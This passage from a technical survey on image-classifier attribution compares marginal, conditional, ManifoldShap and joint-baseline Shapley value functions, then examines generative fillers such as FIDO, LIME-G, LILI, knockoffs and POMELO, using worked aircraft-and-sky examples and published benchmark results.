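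Models that nobody has tampered with can also receive different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models on 24 tabular datasets, using only cases where both predicted the same class. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between the two SHAP rankings was below 0.5. The disagreement was greatest between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. Off-manifold queries may have contributed, but the study does not isolate their effect. The paired models may also have differed on the data itself, since two models can predict the same class with different probabilities.

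### Photographs with planted evidence

Researchers can create a known answer for photographs by planting a clue. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of each class had it, and in a third, none did.

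The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their AUROC for separating dogs from cats was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. A good attribution method should therefore give the watermark much more weight in these networks than in the others.

None of the five methods that Clark and colleagues tested did this convincingly. The researchers measured the ratio of the average attribution per pixel in the watermarked area to the average across the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 when the test picture had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, whichever data the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training or equally common in both classes explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter,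 which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

Clark and colleagues found a similar result with the brightness of whole pictures. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles and made brightness a useful clue for some of the networks. With four of the five methods, the attribution to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was and little on what the network had learned.

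These results are a reason for caution about attribution in general. A map that highlights a watermark is poor evidence on its own that the network uses the watermark, because the map might have highlighted any bright, sharp-edged shape. The experiments are limited because each used a single network design, and because the networks may have had to process even an uninformative watermark to ignore it. But the second limitation would not explain why a useful watermark got so little extra attribution.

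The results are much weaker evidence about off-manifold inputs. The methods tested were Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, all of which trace the output back through the network's layers. The experiments did not include LIME, KernelSHAP or RISE, or compare realistic fillers with unrealistic ones. The watermark did get more attribution in networks trained on images without watermarks, but the unfamiliar input was the photograph being explained, with no part of it hidden.

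One result from Clark and colleagues resembles the problem of choosing a filler. When they reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white instead of black, the networks were as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area got without the watermark. Gradient SHAP compares each picture with a reference image, here all zeros. Reversing the encoding turned the reference from black to white, which is closer to the pale watermark, and this probably explains the result.

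In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested methods including LIME and SHAP. They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, but assigned the labels at random so that the birds gave no clue to them. They altered every picture that had one particular label of the two, for example by blurring part of it or adding a watermark. In 70% of the runs, the network was more than 95% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the alteration. Nearly all of the attribution should therefore fall within the area that the alteration could affect.

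None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in the right area when that area covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for a random map. This is direct evidence that LIME and SHAP can be wrong about photographs, but the cause could be the filler, the shape of the regions or too few masks.

Some of the error must come from something other than masking. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) used rendered images of artificial birds and included birds with missing parts in the training data, so removing a beak or a wing did not produce an unfamiliar picture. It compared each part's attribution with the change in the output when only that part was removed. All the methods examined ranked the parts poorly, including LIME and RISE but also methods that don't hide any of the image. A single score per part may be too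 crude a summary of what these networks do.

To isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set a network's weights by hand so that they could change its behaviour off the data and leave everything else alone. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs which colour is most common, so the relevant pixels are known exactly. An optional set of extra channels responds to any colour outside the dataset and feeds into the counts through random connections. These channels have no effect on the dataset's own pictures, but filling removed pixels with a new colour can change the output unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the channels made the usual tests of attributions unreliable, because those tests also alter pixels and record the change in output. Filling with the dataset's background colour would avoid the problem,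 since the extra channels don't respond to it, but ordinary photographs have no such safe colour.

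## Should hidden regions be filled according to what the visible ones imply?

Researchers disagree about whether to fill hidden regions with content that suits the rest of the picture, as the conditional value function does. One reason to do so is that no fixed filler is safe for ordinary photographs. The dispute is partly about artefacts, but even with a perfect generator of hidden content, conditional filling would give credit to regions that the classifier ignores.

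### An aircraft and a patch of sky

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a picture contains an aircraft and 0 otherwise, whatever the surroundings. Each picture has two regions, one that may or may not contain an aircraft and one that shows either open sky or something else. Half of all pictures contain an aircraft, half show open sky, and 90% have both or neither. We want to explain the classifier's output of 1 for a picture of an aircraft against the sky.

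| Visible | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| aircraft | 1 | 1 |
| sky | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional filling differ only when the sky is visible and the aircraft is hidden. Half of all pictures contain an aircraft, but 90% of the pictures with sky do. Marginal filling gives Shapley values of 0.50 for the aircraft and 0 for the sky, while conditional filling gives 0.30 for the aircraft and 0.20 for the sky.

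Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Changing the sky alone never changes the output, so its marginal score is 0. Its conditional score is 0.20 because someone who sees only the sky has good reason to expect an aircraft, and therefore a high output.

The result of conditional filling looks stranger for a picture of empty sky. The classifier outputs 0, but the sky still gets an attribution of 0.20, and the region without an aircraft gets −0.70. Marginal filling gives them 0 and −0.50.

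### The case for conditional filling

Frye and colleagues argue for conditional filling because a classifier's output on pictures unlike its training data is largely accidental, and an explanation should not depend on it. With conditional filling, models that agree on every picture that could come from the data distribution get the same attribution.

This guarantee also means that conditional scores may not show which region a classifier uses. If aircraft and sky always went together, a classifier that responded only to sky would get the same conditional scores as the aircraft detector, 0.25 for each region. Marginal filling would distinguish the two classifiers, but only by querying them on pictures that never occur, such as an aircraft with no sky.

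This difference affects predictions only if people use the classifier on pictures unlike the old ones. For example, if an airport points a camera at a runway, the aircraft detector will work and the sky detector will fail, and identical attributions would have hidden that risk.

When the regions match in only 90% of pictures, the classifiers disagree on the other 10%, and their conditional attributions differ slightly. The sky detector's scores are 0.20 for the aircraft and 0.30 for the sky, and the aircraft detector's scores are the reverse.

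### The case for marginal filling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the classifier as a machine whose inputs cause its output. Aircraft and sky may depend on each other in the world, but anyone can change one input of a program and leave the others alone. Judea Pearl's theory of causality writes such an intervention as do(X_S = x_S), to distinguish it from merely observing that X_S equals x_S. Setting some inputs by hand has no effect on the distribution of the rest, so

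E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]

where Y is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which many authors therefore call interventional. The argument requires no knowledge of how aircraft and sky influence each other. If it is right, the marginal version was never a rough approximation to the conditional one, and efforts to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates are a mistake.

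Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from axioms. Their Dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. In one of their examples, the model is y², and the data consist almost entirely of the points (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, plus a very rare point (5, 5). The output at the rare point is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Because x = 5 identifies that point as surely as y = 5, conditional filling divides the difference equally and gives each feature about 11.25, even though x does not appear in the formula. They also fitted a linear model to data on diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional filling also credited the other seven. They warn that someone checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that it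 does.

This is consistent with the theorem that Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom, because the theorem is about v, while Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom is about the model f. In the aircraft example, revealing the sky raises the conditional v from 0.5 to 0.9, so the sky is not a dummy in the game, even though the classifier's output does not depend on it.

For photographs, marginal filling guarantees zero credit for fewer regions than the axiom suggests. The guarantee applies only if no content in the region can change the output in any combination, including splices of different pictures. A trained network's output might not depend on the sky in any real photograph, but still change when there is a hard edge between the sky and a carpet from a donor picture. Marginal filling would then give the sky some credit. As a defender of the interventional view can point out, that edge really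 does affect the output, but the credit would still mislead a user who wants to know how the network handles photographs.

Conditional filling also requires estimating what the hidden regions contain. The most obvious method, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider, is to average the classifier's output over the training examples that match the visible features exactly. This fails if every feature value is unique to the picture being explained. Only that picture then matches, so revealing any single region already gives the final prediction, and all the regions get equal scores. For a picture with 50 superpixels whose output is 0.80 above average, each superpixel would score 0.016, regardless of how the classifier uses it. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be. In Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes experiment, different tolerances produced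 different attributions.

### Which answer a user needs

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right way to fill hidden regions depends on the goal. They recommend marginal filling for understanding a particular model and conditional filling for using a model to learn about the world.

Their example of the first kind is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loan records and set up to ten of each applicant's features to their averages, in order of Shapley value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. However, this test was bound to favour marginal filling, because the marginal score of feature i in a linear model is β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is its coefficient and μ_i its mean. Setting the feature to its mean changes the output by exactly that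 amount.

For the second kind, they used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional filling also gave credit to genes that the lasso had left out. Chen and colleagues also spread the credit while keeping marginal filling, by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated genes. Changing the model can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the value function.

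Credit for an unused feature can also be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years in data on 25,535 people, using a model that included waist circumference but not body mass index. Conditional filling still gave credit to body mass index. Chen and colleagues point out that the same effect could expose a model that excludes a sensitive characteristic but relies on others that correlate with it. Sundararajan and Najmi regard such credit as a false alarm. They disagree with Chen and colleagues about what it means for a model to "use" a characteristic, and this can't be settled by the attribution itself.

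The same division applies to images. An engineer checking whether a classifier will find an aircraft on a runway should want the sky to score zero if the classifier ignores it. A doctor using a classifier to learn which tissues carry information about a disease may want credit for every informative region, including those the network ignores. Conditional scores also suit anyone predicting the classifier's output from a partly obstructed view.

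A third position uses the causal relations between features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) applies interventions to the real-world features, so setting one also changes the features it causes. If a common cause links two features, the result equals the marginal version. Aircraft and sky are linked this way, because the photographer's choice of scene determines both, but an aircraft causes its own shadow. Suppose the aircraft and shadow regions match in 90% of pictures. If a classifier responds only to shadows, the aircraft would get 0.20 and the shadow 0.30. If it responds only to aircraft, the shadow would get nothing, because adding a shadow does not produce an aircraft. This approach requires a causal diagram of the regions, which is rarely available for photographs.

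### Restricting the intervention to plausible pictures

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap, which keeps the intervention but ignores its implausible results:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

Z is the set of inputs that count as plausible. In practice, one fills the hidden regions with donor content as in marginal filling, discards every result outside Z and averages the classifier's outputs over the rest. Taufiq and colleagues suggest either including in Z every input whose probability density exceeds a threshold ε, or choosing the threshold so that Z contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9%.

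If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, their ManifoldShap values v(S) also differ by at most δ. Among value functions that average outputs over a distribution and have this guarantee, ManifoldShap uses a distribution as close as possible to the marginal one.

In their experiment with two correlated features, ManifoldShap ranked the ignored feature first for 4% of the points with the original model and about 10% with the altered one. Conditional filling made this mistake far more often with the original model, and interventional filling made it far more often with the altered one. They also built classifiers that relied only on race for inputs within the data distribution and only on two irrelevant columns for inputs outside it. ManifoldShap never ranked an irrelevant column first. However, they had altered these classifiers only outside Z, where ManifoldShap does not query them, so the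 test covered only the case where the defender knows exactly where the alteration begins.

ManifoldShap can still credit the sky in the aircraft example, although the model ignores it. An aircraft without sky and sky without an aircraft each make up 5% of pictures. If the threshold is below 0.05, Z includes all four combinations and ManifoldShap gives the marginal scores of 0.50 for the aircraft and 0 for the sky. If the threshold is slightly above 0.05, Z excludes the two rare combinations. Showing the sky then leaves only donors with an aircraft, and both scores become 0.25. The sky gets more credit than with conditional filling, which still gives the rare pictures a small weight. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that ManifoldShap gives a less accurate account of what the model uses when the plausible set is sparse, as it is for photographs.

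This approach is also difficult in practice, because almost every splice of two photographs would fall outside Z. If one in 10,000 were acceptable, collecting 100 usable fillings for each of 1,000 masks would take about a billion draws. A separate classifier could check the draws without running the model being explained, but it would have to recognise plausible photographs reliably. If no donor fits, the formula is undefined. Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap on synthetic and tabular data, where suitable donors are much easier to find.

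### Multiplying the output by the density

Yeh, Lee, Liu and Ravikumar, in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep a fixed filler r and multiply the classifier's output by the probability density p of the filled picture:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄) · p(x_S, r_S̄)

They call this the joint baseline value function. An implausible picture has a density near zero, so the classifier's output on it hardly affects the attribution. They prove that the joint baseline is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, which apply to the model and the density together. One axiom, robustness, requires that if the difference between two models, multiplied by the density, is at most ε everywhere, their values of v(S) differ by at most a constant times ε.

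Conditional filling does not meet this standard. It divides by the probability of the visible part, so when that part is unusual, the model's outputs on rare pictures can dominate the average. In a test on census data, Yeh and colleagues retrained a network to hide its reliance on sex while keeping over 99% of its predictions the same. The importance assigned to sex fell by more than half with conditional filling, but only slightly with the joint baseline. Frye and colleagues' guarantee requires the models to agree on rare pictures too, so agreement on nearly all the data is not enough.

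The main objection to the joint baseline is that it explains f · p instead of the classifier. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model f = exp(x_1²/2). The density p is proportional to exp(−x_1²/2 − x_2²/2), so f · p depends only on x_2, and x_1 gets no credit even though it is the only feature the model uses.

In the aircraft example, with "no aircraft, no sky" as the filler, v is 0 when neither region is visible, 0.05 when only the aircraft is, 0 when only the sky is and 0.45 when both are. The scores are 0.25 for the aircraft and 0.20 for the sky. They add up to 0.45, which most users would struggle to interpret.

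| Value function | Aircraft | Sky | The scores add up to | When is a region sure to get zero? | What photographs require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 | f(x) − f(r) | when the model ignores it | a filler |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0 | f(x) − E[f(X)] | when the model ignores it | donor pictures |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.20 | f(x) − E[f(X)] | when it also carries no information about the other regions | a model of hidden content |
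| ManifoldShap, rare pairs excluded | 0.25 | 0.25 | f(x) − E[f(X) given X ∈ Z] | when it also has no bearing on whether a picture is in Z | a test for Z and donors that pass it |
| Joint baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | f(x)p(x) − f(r)p(r) | when it also has no effect on the density | a filler and a density estimate |

If the regions and the density stay the same, all five are linear in the ordinary sense, meaning that the attribution of a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which conditional filling fails the linearity axiom, but the models they add have different lists of features.

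Symmetry is less straightforward, because two interchangeable features with equal values can get different scores from marginal or conditional filling if their averages differ. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a flaw, but Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

Yeh and colleagues estimate the density by training a second network to distinguish real pictures from filled ones. If that network gives a picture probability c of being real, the estimated density is proportional to c/(1 − c). In the census test they kept c between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, so no two density estimates could differ by more than a factor of about 9,800. True densities of photographs can differ far more, since a 1% difference per dimension across 150,528 dimensions compounds to a factor of about 10^650. With exact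 densities, p would determine the product almost regardless of the classifier's output.

They also tried the method on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Training the density network took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate that estimates the conditional version. They then removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 pictures and recorded how quickly the output fell. The average height of the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.504 for the plain baseline, 0.549 for the joint baseline and 0.556 for the conditional version. When they measured f · p instead, the joint baseline did best, with 0.207 against 0.270 and 0.348 for the other two. The joint baseline's scores also correlated best with the changes in output when they removed random sets of pixels, but all three correlations were below 0.2.

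### A limit on both sides

A user may want to infer from a feature's score how the output would respond to a small change in that feature, such as making a region slightly brighter. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a broad class of attribution methods, no rule for making this inference is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The result does not depend on unfamiliar inputs.

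The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X follows the method's reference distribution. Linear has a stricter meaning here than in the comparison above. If the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score may depend only on its own function and its own distribution. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to behave differently near the picture and further from it, as neural networks can.

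Suppose a model f has one input feature, a region's brightness, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 in our picture. Completeness then requires the feature's score to be f(0.5) minus the average output of f.

- A model that always outputs 0.5 gets a score of 0.
- A model that outputs 0 below 0.4, rises steadily to 1 at 0.6 and then stays there also gets a score of 0, although it is very sensitive to small changes around 0.5.
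- A model that outputs 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6 and drops quickly to 0 outside that range gets about 0.4, although small changes have no effect.

Neither a zero score nor a large one therefore shows whether the model is sensitive to the region. All three models could get their scores from ordinary pictures alone, so better fillers would not help.

The theorem covers baseline and marginal Shapley values. As stated, it does not cover conditional Shapley values when the regions depend on each other, because those values are not linear in the required sense. For example, the aircraft detector's function for the sky is zero everywhere, but the sky's conditional Shapley value is 0.20.

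But the same ambiguity affects conditional filling. If a model uses only region j, the conditional score of that region is

φ_j = f(x_j) − Σ_S w(S) · E[ f(X_j) | X_S = x_S ]

where S runs over the sets of other regions and w(S) is the Shapley weight. For the aircraft detector this is 1 − (½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.9) = 0.30. The empty set always has a weight of 1/d, so the score depends on the model's average output over all pictures. Changing the model only for contents far from x_j can therefore change the score by any amount if the output is unbounded, as a logit is, and leave the model's behaviour near the picture as it was. Conditional filling offers no escape for users with this kind of question.

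Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but it is about what users can infer from a score. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested such inferences on trained networks. SHAP, LIME and three gradient-based methods did about as well as random guessing on image data when the features were single pixels. The tests involved small changes to a pixel's value, so they do not show that the scores are useless for predicting what happens when a whole region disappears. For questions about local behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again. The engineer at the airport could do this with photographs of parked aircraft.

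### Current practice

In 2023, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* still described the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values as an ongoing debate. By October 2026, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) had written in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the marginal perspective "has proven dominant" in recent work. They add that the most widely used open-source packages use it and that SHAP's original authors have come to favour it for its causal interpretation. As early as 2019, Janzing and colleagues noted that SHAP's software for decision trees had already switched to the marginal version.

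This consensus does not extend easily to photographs. Whitehouse and colleagues develop confidence intervals for average SHAP scores, but their theory requires spliced inputs and real data to have the same support, meaning that they cover the same range of possibilities. They note that this condition generally fails when some splices could never occur as real data, which is the normal case for photographs. SHAP's image software also departs from the marginal definition, because it does not draw its fillers from many donor pictures. Filling with a fixed array is still an intervention, but it uses a single donor that the user has to choose. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study state which value function it used.

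## Can generated content fill the gaps without leaving the manifold?

Conditional filling needs plausible content for the hidden regions, and donor photographs almost never supply any that fits. An inpainter, a generative model that fills a hole in a picture with content suited to its surroundings, can produce it to order. Using one in LIME changes a single step of the algorithm. The hidden regions get the inpainter's output G for that particular mask instead of a fixed filler:

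x̄ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ G(m, x)

Agarwal and Nguyen tried inpainting on their freight car image. Hiding a piece of the car with grey had lowered the probability from 0.832 to 0.391, but inpainting that piece gave 0.840. Hiding the background with grey had lowered it to 0.003, but inpainting the background gave 0.898. When the inpainter replaced the whole car, the probability fell to 0.001. So the grey patches caused both earlier drops. The classifier may still use scenery, because the inpainter filled the background with new scenery that suited the car.

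### From FIDO-CA to LIME-G

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used this idea in an attribution method called FIDO, for "Fill-In the DropOut region". They start from the conditional value function and replace the unknown true distribution of the hidden content with that of a generative model. The best of the six fillers they tried was CA-GAN, an inpainter that can use texture from the visible parts of the picture. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones.) FIDO with this filler is called FIDO-CA.

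FIDO searches for a good mask, whereas LIME averages over random ones. FIDO gives each pixel a probability of being hidden, starts all of them at 0.5, and adjusts them over 300 batches of random masks. One version looks for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the prediction, and the other for the smallest region that preserves it when the inpainter fills in everything else. The final probabilities form the attribution map, which takes about a minute to compute on one graphics processor (GPU).

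Chang and colleagues tested the maps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a measure called the saliency metric. One draws the smallest box around the highlighted area, enlarges its contents to full size and runs the classifier on the result. If the box covers a fraction a of the picture and the class gets probability p, the metric is

ln(max(a, 0.05)) − ln p

A lower value is better, because it means a small part of the picture is enough for a confident prediction. FIDO scored −0.021 with CA-GAN, but between 0.728 and 0.836 with mean colour, blur or random colours. Boxes that people had drawn around the objects scored 0.392, which is also worse than FIDO with CA-GAN.

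The same maps located objects poorly. In 57.0% of the pictures, the box around the highlighted area did not match the true box closely enough to count as correct, while a fixed box in the centre of every picture failed in only 46.9%. Chang and colleagues had not expected a close match, because a map that keeps only the most informative pixels need not cover a whole object.

Agarwal and Nguyen used the same inpainter, also called DeepFill-v1, in three existing methods. Their version of LIME is called LIME-G. In their test on 1,000 photographs of birds, the classifier's accuracy was 8.9% when the inpainter replaced the birds, compared with 26.4% for blur and 13.3% for grey.

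By this measure, inpainting removes more of the evidence than blur or grey does. But random noise lowered the accuracy further, to 4.4%, even though noise in the shape of a bird looks nothing like a photograph. The test therefore measures how much evidence is left and is a poor measure of realism. A perfect conditional filler shouldn't get the lowest possible accuracy either. Reeds and open water make some species more likely than others, so some of its fillings should contain the right bird.

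### How realistic are the filled pictures?

Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainter whose layers combine information from the whole picture, not just a small neighbourhood. Their method, LILI (Leveraging Inpainting for Local Interpretability), follows LIME apart from the inpainting and an adjustment to the masks described below. On the band-aid photograph where LIME failed with eight simple fillers, LILI ranked the band-aid first but LIME-G did not.

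To measure realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of pictures. Inception-v3 turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, the activations of its last pooling layer. One then computes the mean vector and the covariance matrix of these numbers for the real pictures (μ, Σ) and for the filled ones (μ_g, Σ_g). The squared distance is

d² = ‖μ − μ_g‖² + trace( Σ + Σ_g − 2(ΣΣ_g)^½ )

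With a single activation, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 0 and 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the result is 2.

Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,000 masked versions, five per photograph. The table gives these distances along with their other results.

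| Method | Filler | Fréchet distance | Saliency metric (mean) | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | mean colour of the superpixel | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 | 0.723 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 | 0.852 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

LaMa's pictures were by far the closest to real photographs. DeepFill's were further away than pictures with plain patches of colour, so a generative filler isn't always better than a crude one. Lindl and colleagues don't explain DeepFill's result, but a likely reason is that LIME's masks hide about half the picture in irregular pieces and leave the inpainter little intact context. Mean colour also has an advantage because the information it leaks preserves the picture's broad layout.

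An inpainter can achieve a low Fréchet distance by restoring the hidden content instead of inventing a realistic replacement. If it restored every hidden region exactly, the distance would be zero, but so would every attribution, because no evidence would have been removed. The Fréchet distance is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much evidence the inpainter removes, such as the bird test.

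### Do the attributions improve?

Agarwal and Nguyen compared LIME and LIME-G on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The map failed to locate the object in 28.05% of photographs with LIME and 26.55% with LIME-G, a difference of about 30 photographs. The two methods performed equally on the saliency metric.

The deletion metric gives somewhat better evidence. It removes pixels in order of attribution and averages the class probability as they are removed, so a lower score is better. LIME-G scored 0.117 and LIME 0.136, compared with 0.208 for random maps. LIME-G did better even though the test greys out the removed pixels, which should favour LIME because LIME uses the same filler.

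LILI's advantage on the saliency metric is also modest. Its best average, −1.82, is 0.19 below LIME's, which corresponds to a box about 17% smaller for the same probability. Lindl and colleagues used only 100 photographs, and the middle half of each method's scores spanned more than one unit, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on whether inpainting makes maps more repeatable. Agarwal and Nguyen ran each method five times with different masks and correlated the maps. The average rank correlation was 0.57 for LIME and 0.67 for LIME-G with 50 superpixels, and 0.16 for LIME and 0.38 for LIME-G with 150. Lindl and colleagues ran each method ten times and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed. They found plain LIME the most repeatable and LIME-G the least.

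The studies used different classifiers, segmentations and measures, but the filler probably explains much of the disagreement. Agarwal and Nguyen's version of LIME filled the hidden regions with grey. In a sample of 100,000 pictures masked this way, the ResNet-50 assigned about 20.5% to three classes, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-woods" (a fungus). The original class often got a probability near zero whatever the mask hid, so the regression has little but noise to fit. With inpainted filler, the predictions were almost evenly spread over the classes. Lindl and colleagues' version of LIME used the mean colour of each superpixel, which disturbs a picture much less than grey.

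Inpainting also adds variation, because a superpixel's inpainted content depends on which other superpixels are hidden, whereas its mean colour is the same in every query. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this variation is one reason for LILI's slightly lower agreement. They point out that it can also help when two superpixels belong to one object, because the object then disappears only if both are hidden.

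LIME-G's advantage over LIME in repeatability was clearest on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects. It was less repeatable than LIME mostly on birds and medium-sized objects. Where it was less repeatable, the class probability tended to stay high whatever the mask covered, so the regression again had little to fit.

### Objects that come back

The probability can stay high because the inpainter puts the object back. Lindl and colleagues show a picture of three rose hips. The mask covered them except for thin traces at the edge, which the segmentation program had assigned to neighbouring superpixels. LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from these traces so well that the filled picture closely resembled the original. The classifier's output hardly changed, so LIME would assign the rose hips little or no importance.

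To fix this, LILI enlarges the masks. Before sampling, it extends every superpixel by m pixels on all sides. To hide a set of superpixels, a query then masks the union of their extended versions. With m = 8, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background, and the class probability dropped sharply.

The enlarged masks cover parts of the superpixels that are supposed to stay visible. If the superpixels are squares of 32 by 32 pixels, extending a hidden one by 3 pixels on each side increases its area by 41%, and extending it by 8 more than doubles it. A visible superpixel with hidden neighbours on every side keeps 66% of its area with the 3-pixel extension and 25% with the 8-pixel one. The regression still treats it as fully visible, so its score may be too low and its neighbours' scores too high. LILI's average on the saliency metric was best with 3 pixels and worst with 8, as expected from this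 trade-off, although the differences are small.

Conditional filling should produce a rose hip if the visible traces make one nearly certain, so LaMa's rose hips were strictly correct, and the fault lies with the segmentation that left the traces in view. But filling can also restore removed content without any stray pixels, as when one half of a symmetrical object reveals the other half. Chang and colleagues welcome this effect because it keeps the map concentrated on content that the rest of the picture does not already imply. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, regard it as a source of false negatives, meaning regions that matter to the classifier but get no credit.

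They propose a filler that fits the picture but resembles the hidden content as little as possible. It comes from statistics, where a knockoff is a dummy copy of a variable. A valid set of knockoffs has two properties:

- Exchangeability: swapping any of the original features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
- No extra information: once the original features are known, the knockoffs say nothing more about the outcome.

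If the first property holds, replacing any set of regions with their knockoffs produces images with the same distribution as real ones, so one knockoff image could serve for every mask.

But when pixels depend strongly on each other, a knockoff can differ only slightly from the original. In the example with two pixels that are always equal, suppose the original picture is (1, 1). Replacing only the first pixel must give a possible picture, so its knockoff must be 1, and so must the second pixel's. The knockoff picture is then identical to the original, and every region gets a score of zero. Photographs are close to this case, so a filler that differs much from the original must generally violate exchangeability to some degree.

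Popescu and colleagues tested approximate knockoffs on handwritten digits, using FIDO's search and one knockoff picture per digit. They compared the knockoffs with an inpainter and with switching pixels to the background colour. The knockoffs scored slightly better on average on the saliency metric in most settings, mainly because of the digits 0, 3 and 8. In the version of the search that preserves the prediction, the inpainter did better on most other digits. Knockoffs worked well when they resembled a complementary digit, such as an 8 for a 3, because the map then showed which strokes would turn one into the other. When the knockoff was another typical example of the same digit, the map gave little indication of what would change the prediction. Popescu and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and did not test photographs.

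### Changing the whole picture at once

Inpainting can restore an object as long as part of it stays visible, and random masks rarely hide all of a large object. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) avoids this problem with a version of LIME that uses no masks and alters the entire image in every query.

One of its two generators is a normalising flow, an invertible network that converts a picture into a code z and back. POMELO mixes the code with a randomly drawn one, z*:

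z̃ = (1 − λ) ⊙ z + λ ⊙ z*

The mixing weights λ are random, with a mean of 0.5. Converting z̃ back gives a picture that resembles the original but may have different hair, eyes or lighting. The other generator is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. POMELO reversibly adds noise to the original, then introduces a little randomness while removing the noise.

As no segment is simply hidden or visible, the zeros and ones of the mask need a replacement. POMELO gives segment i a score for how much of it has survived:

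r_i = 1 − D(x_i, x̃_i) / D_max

D is the sum of the differences between the original and new pixel values, and D_max is its largest possible value. A weighted linear regression on these scores then produces the attribution, as in LIME.

Ademi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of hair colour, using portraits of celebrities reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They measured realism with the Mahalanobis score, a distance from the training pictures in the space of a network's activations that takes account of how widely those activations normally vary. Lower values indicate more familiar pictures:

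| Pictures | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|
| Normalising flow | 398 |
| Unaltered portraits | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| Inpainted segments | 418 |
| Mean colour of each segment | 423 |
| Blur | 496 |
| Grey | 611 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
| Black | 717 |

By this score, portraits with black patches are less similar to ordinary portraits than pictures of lorries are. Black filler also shifted the predictions towards black hair. Mean colour came close to the generative fillers, probably because the segments are small. Each of the 65 segments covers only about 63 pixels, so averaging its colour does little more than coarsen the picture.

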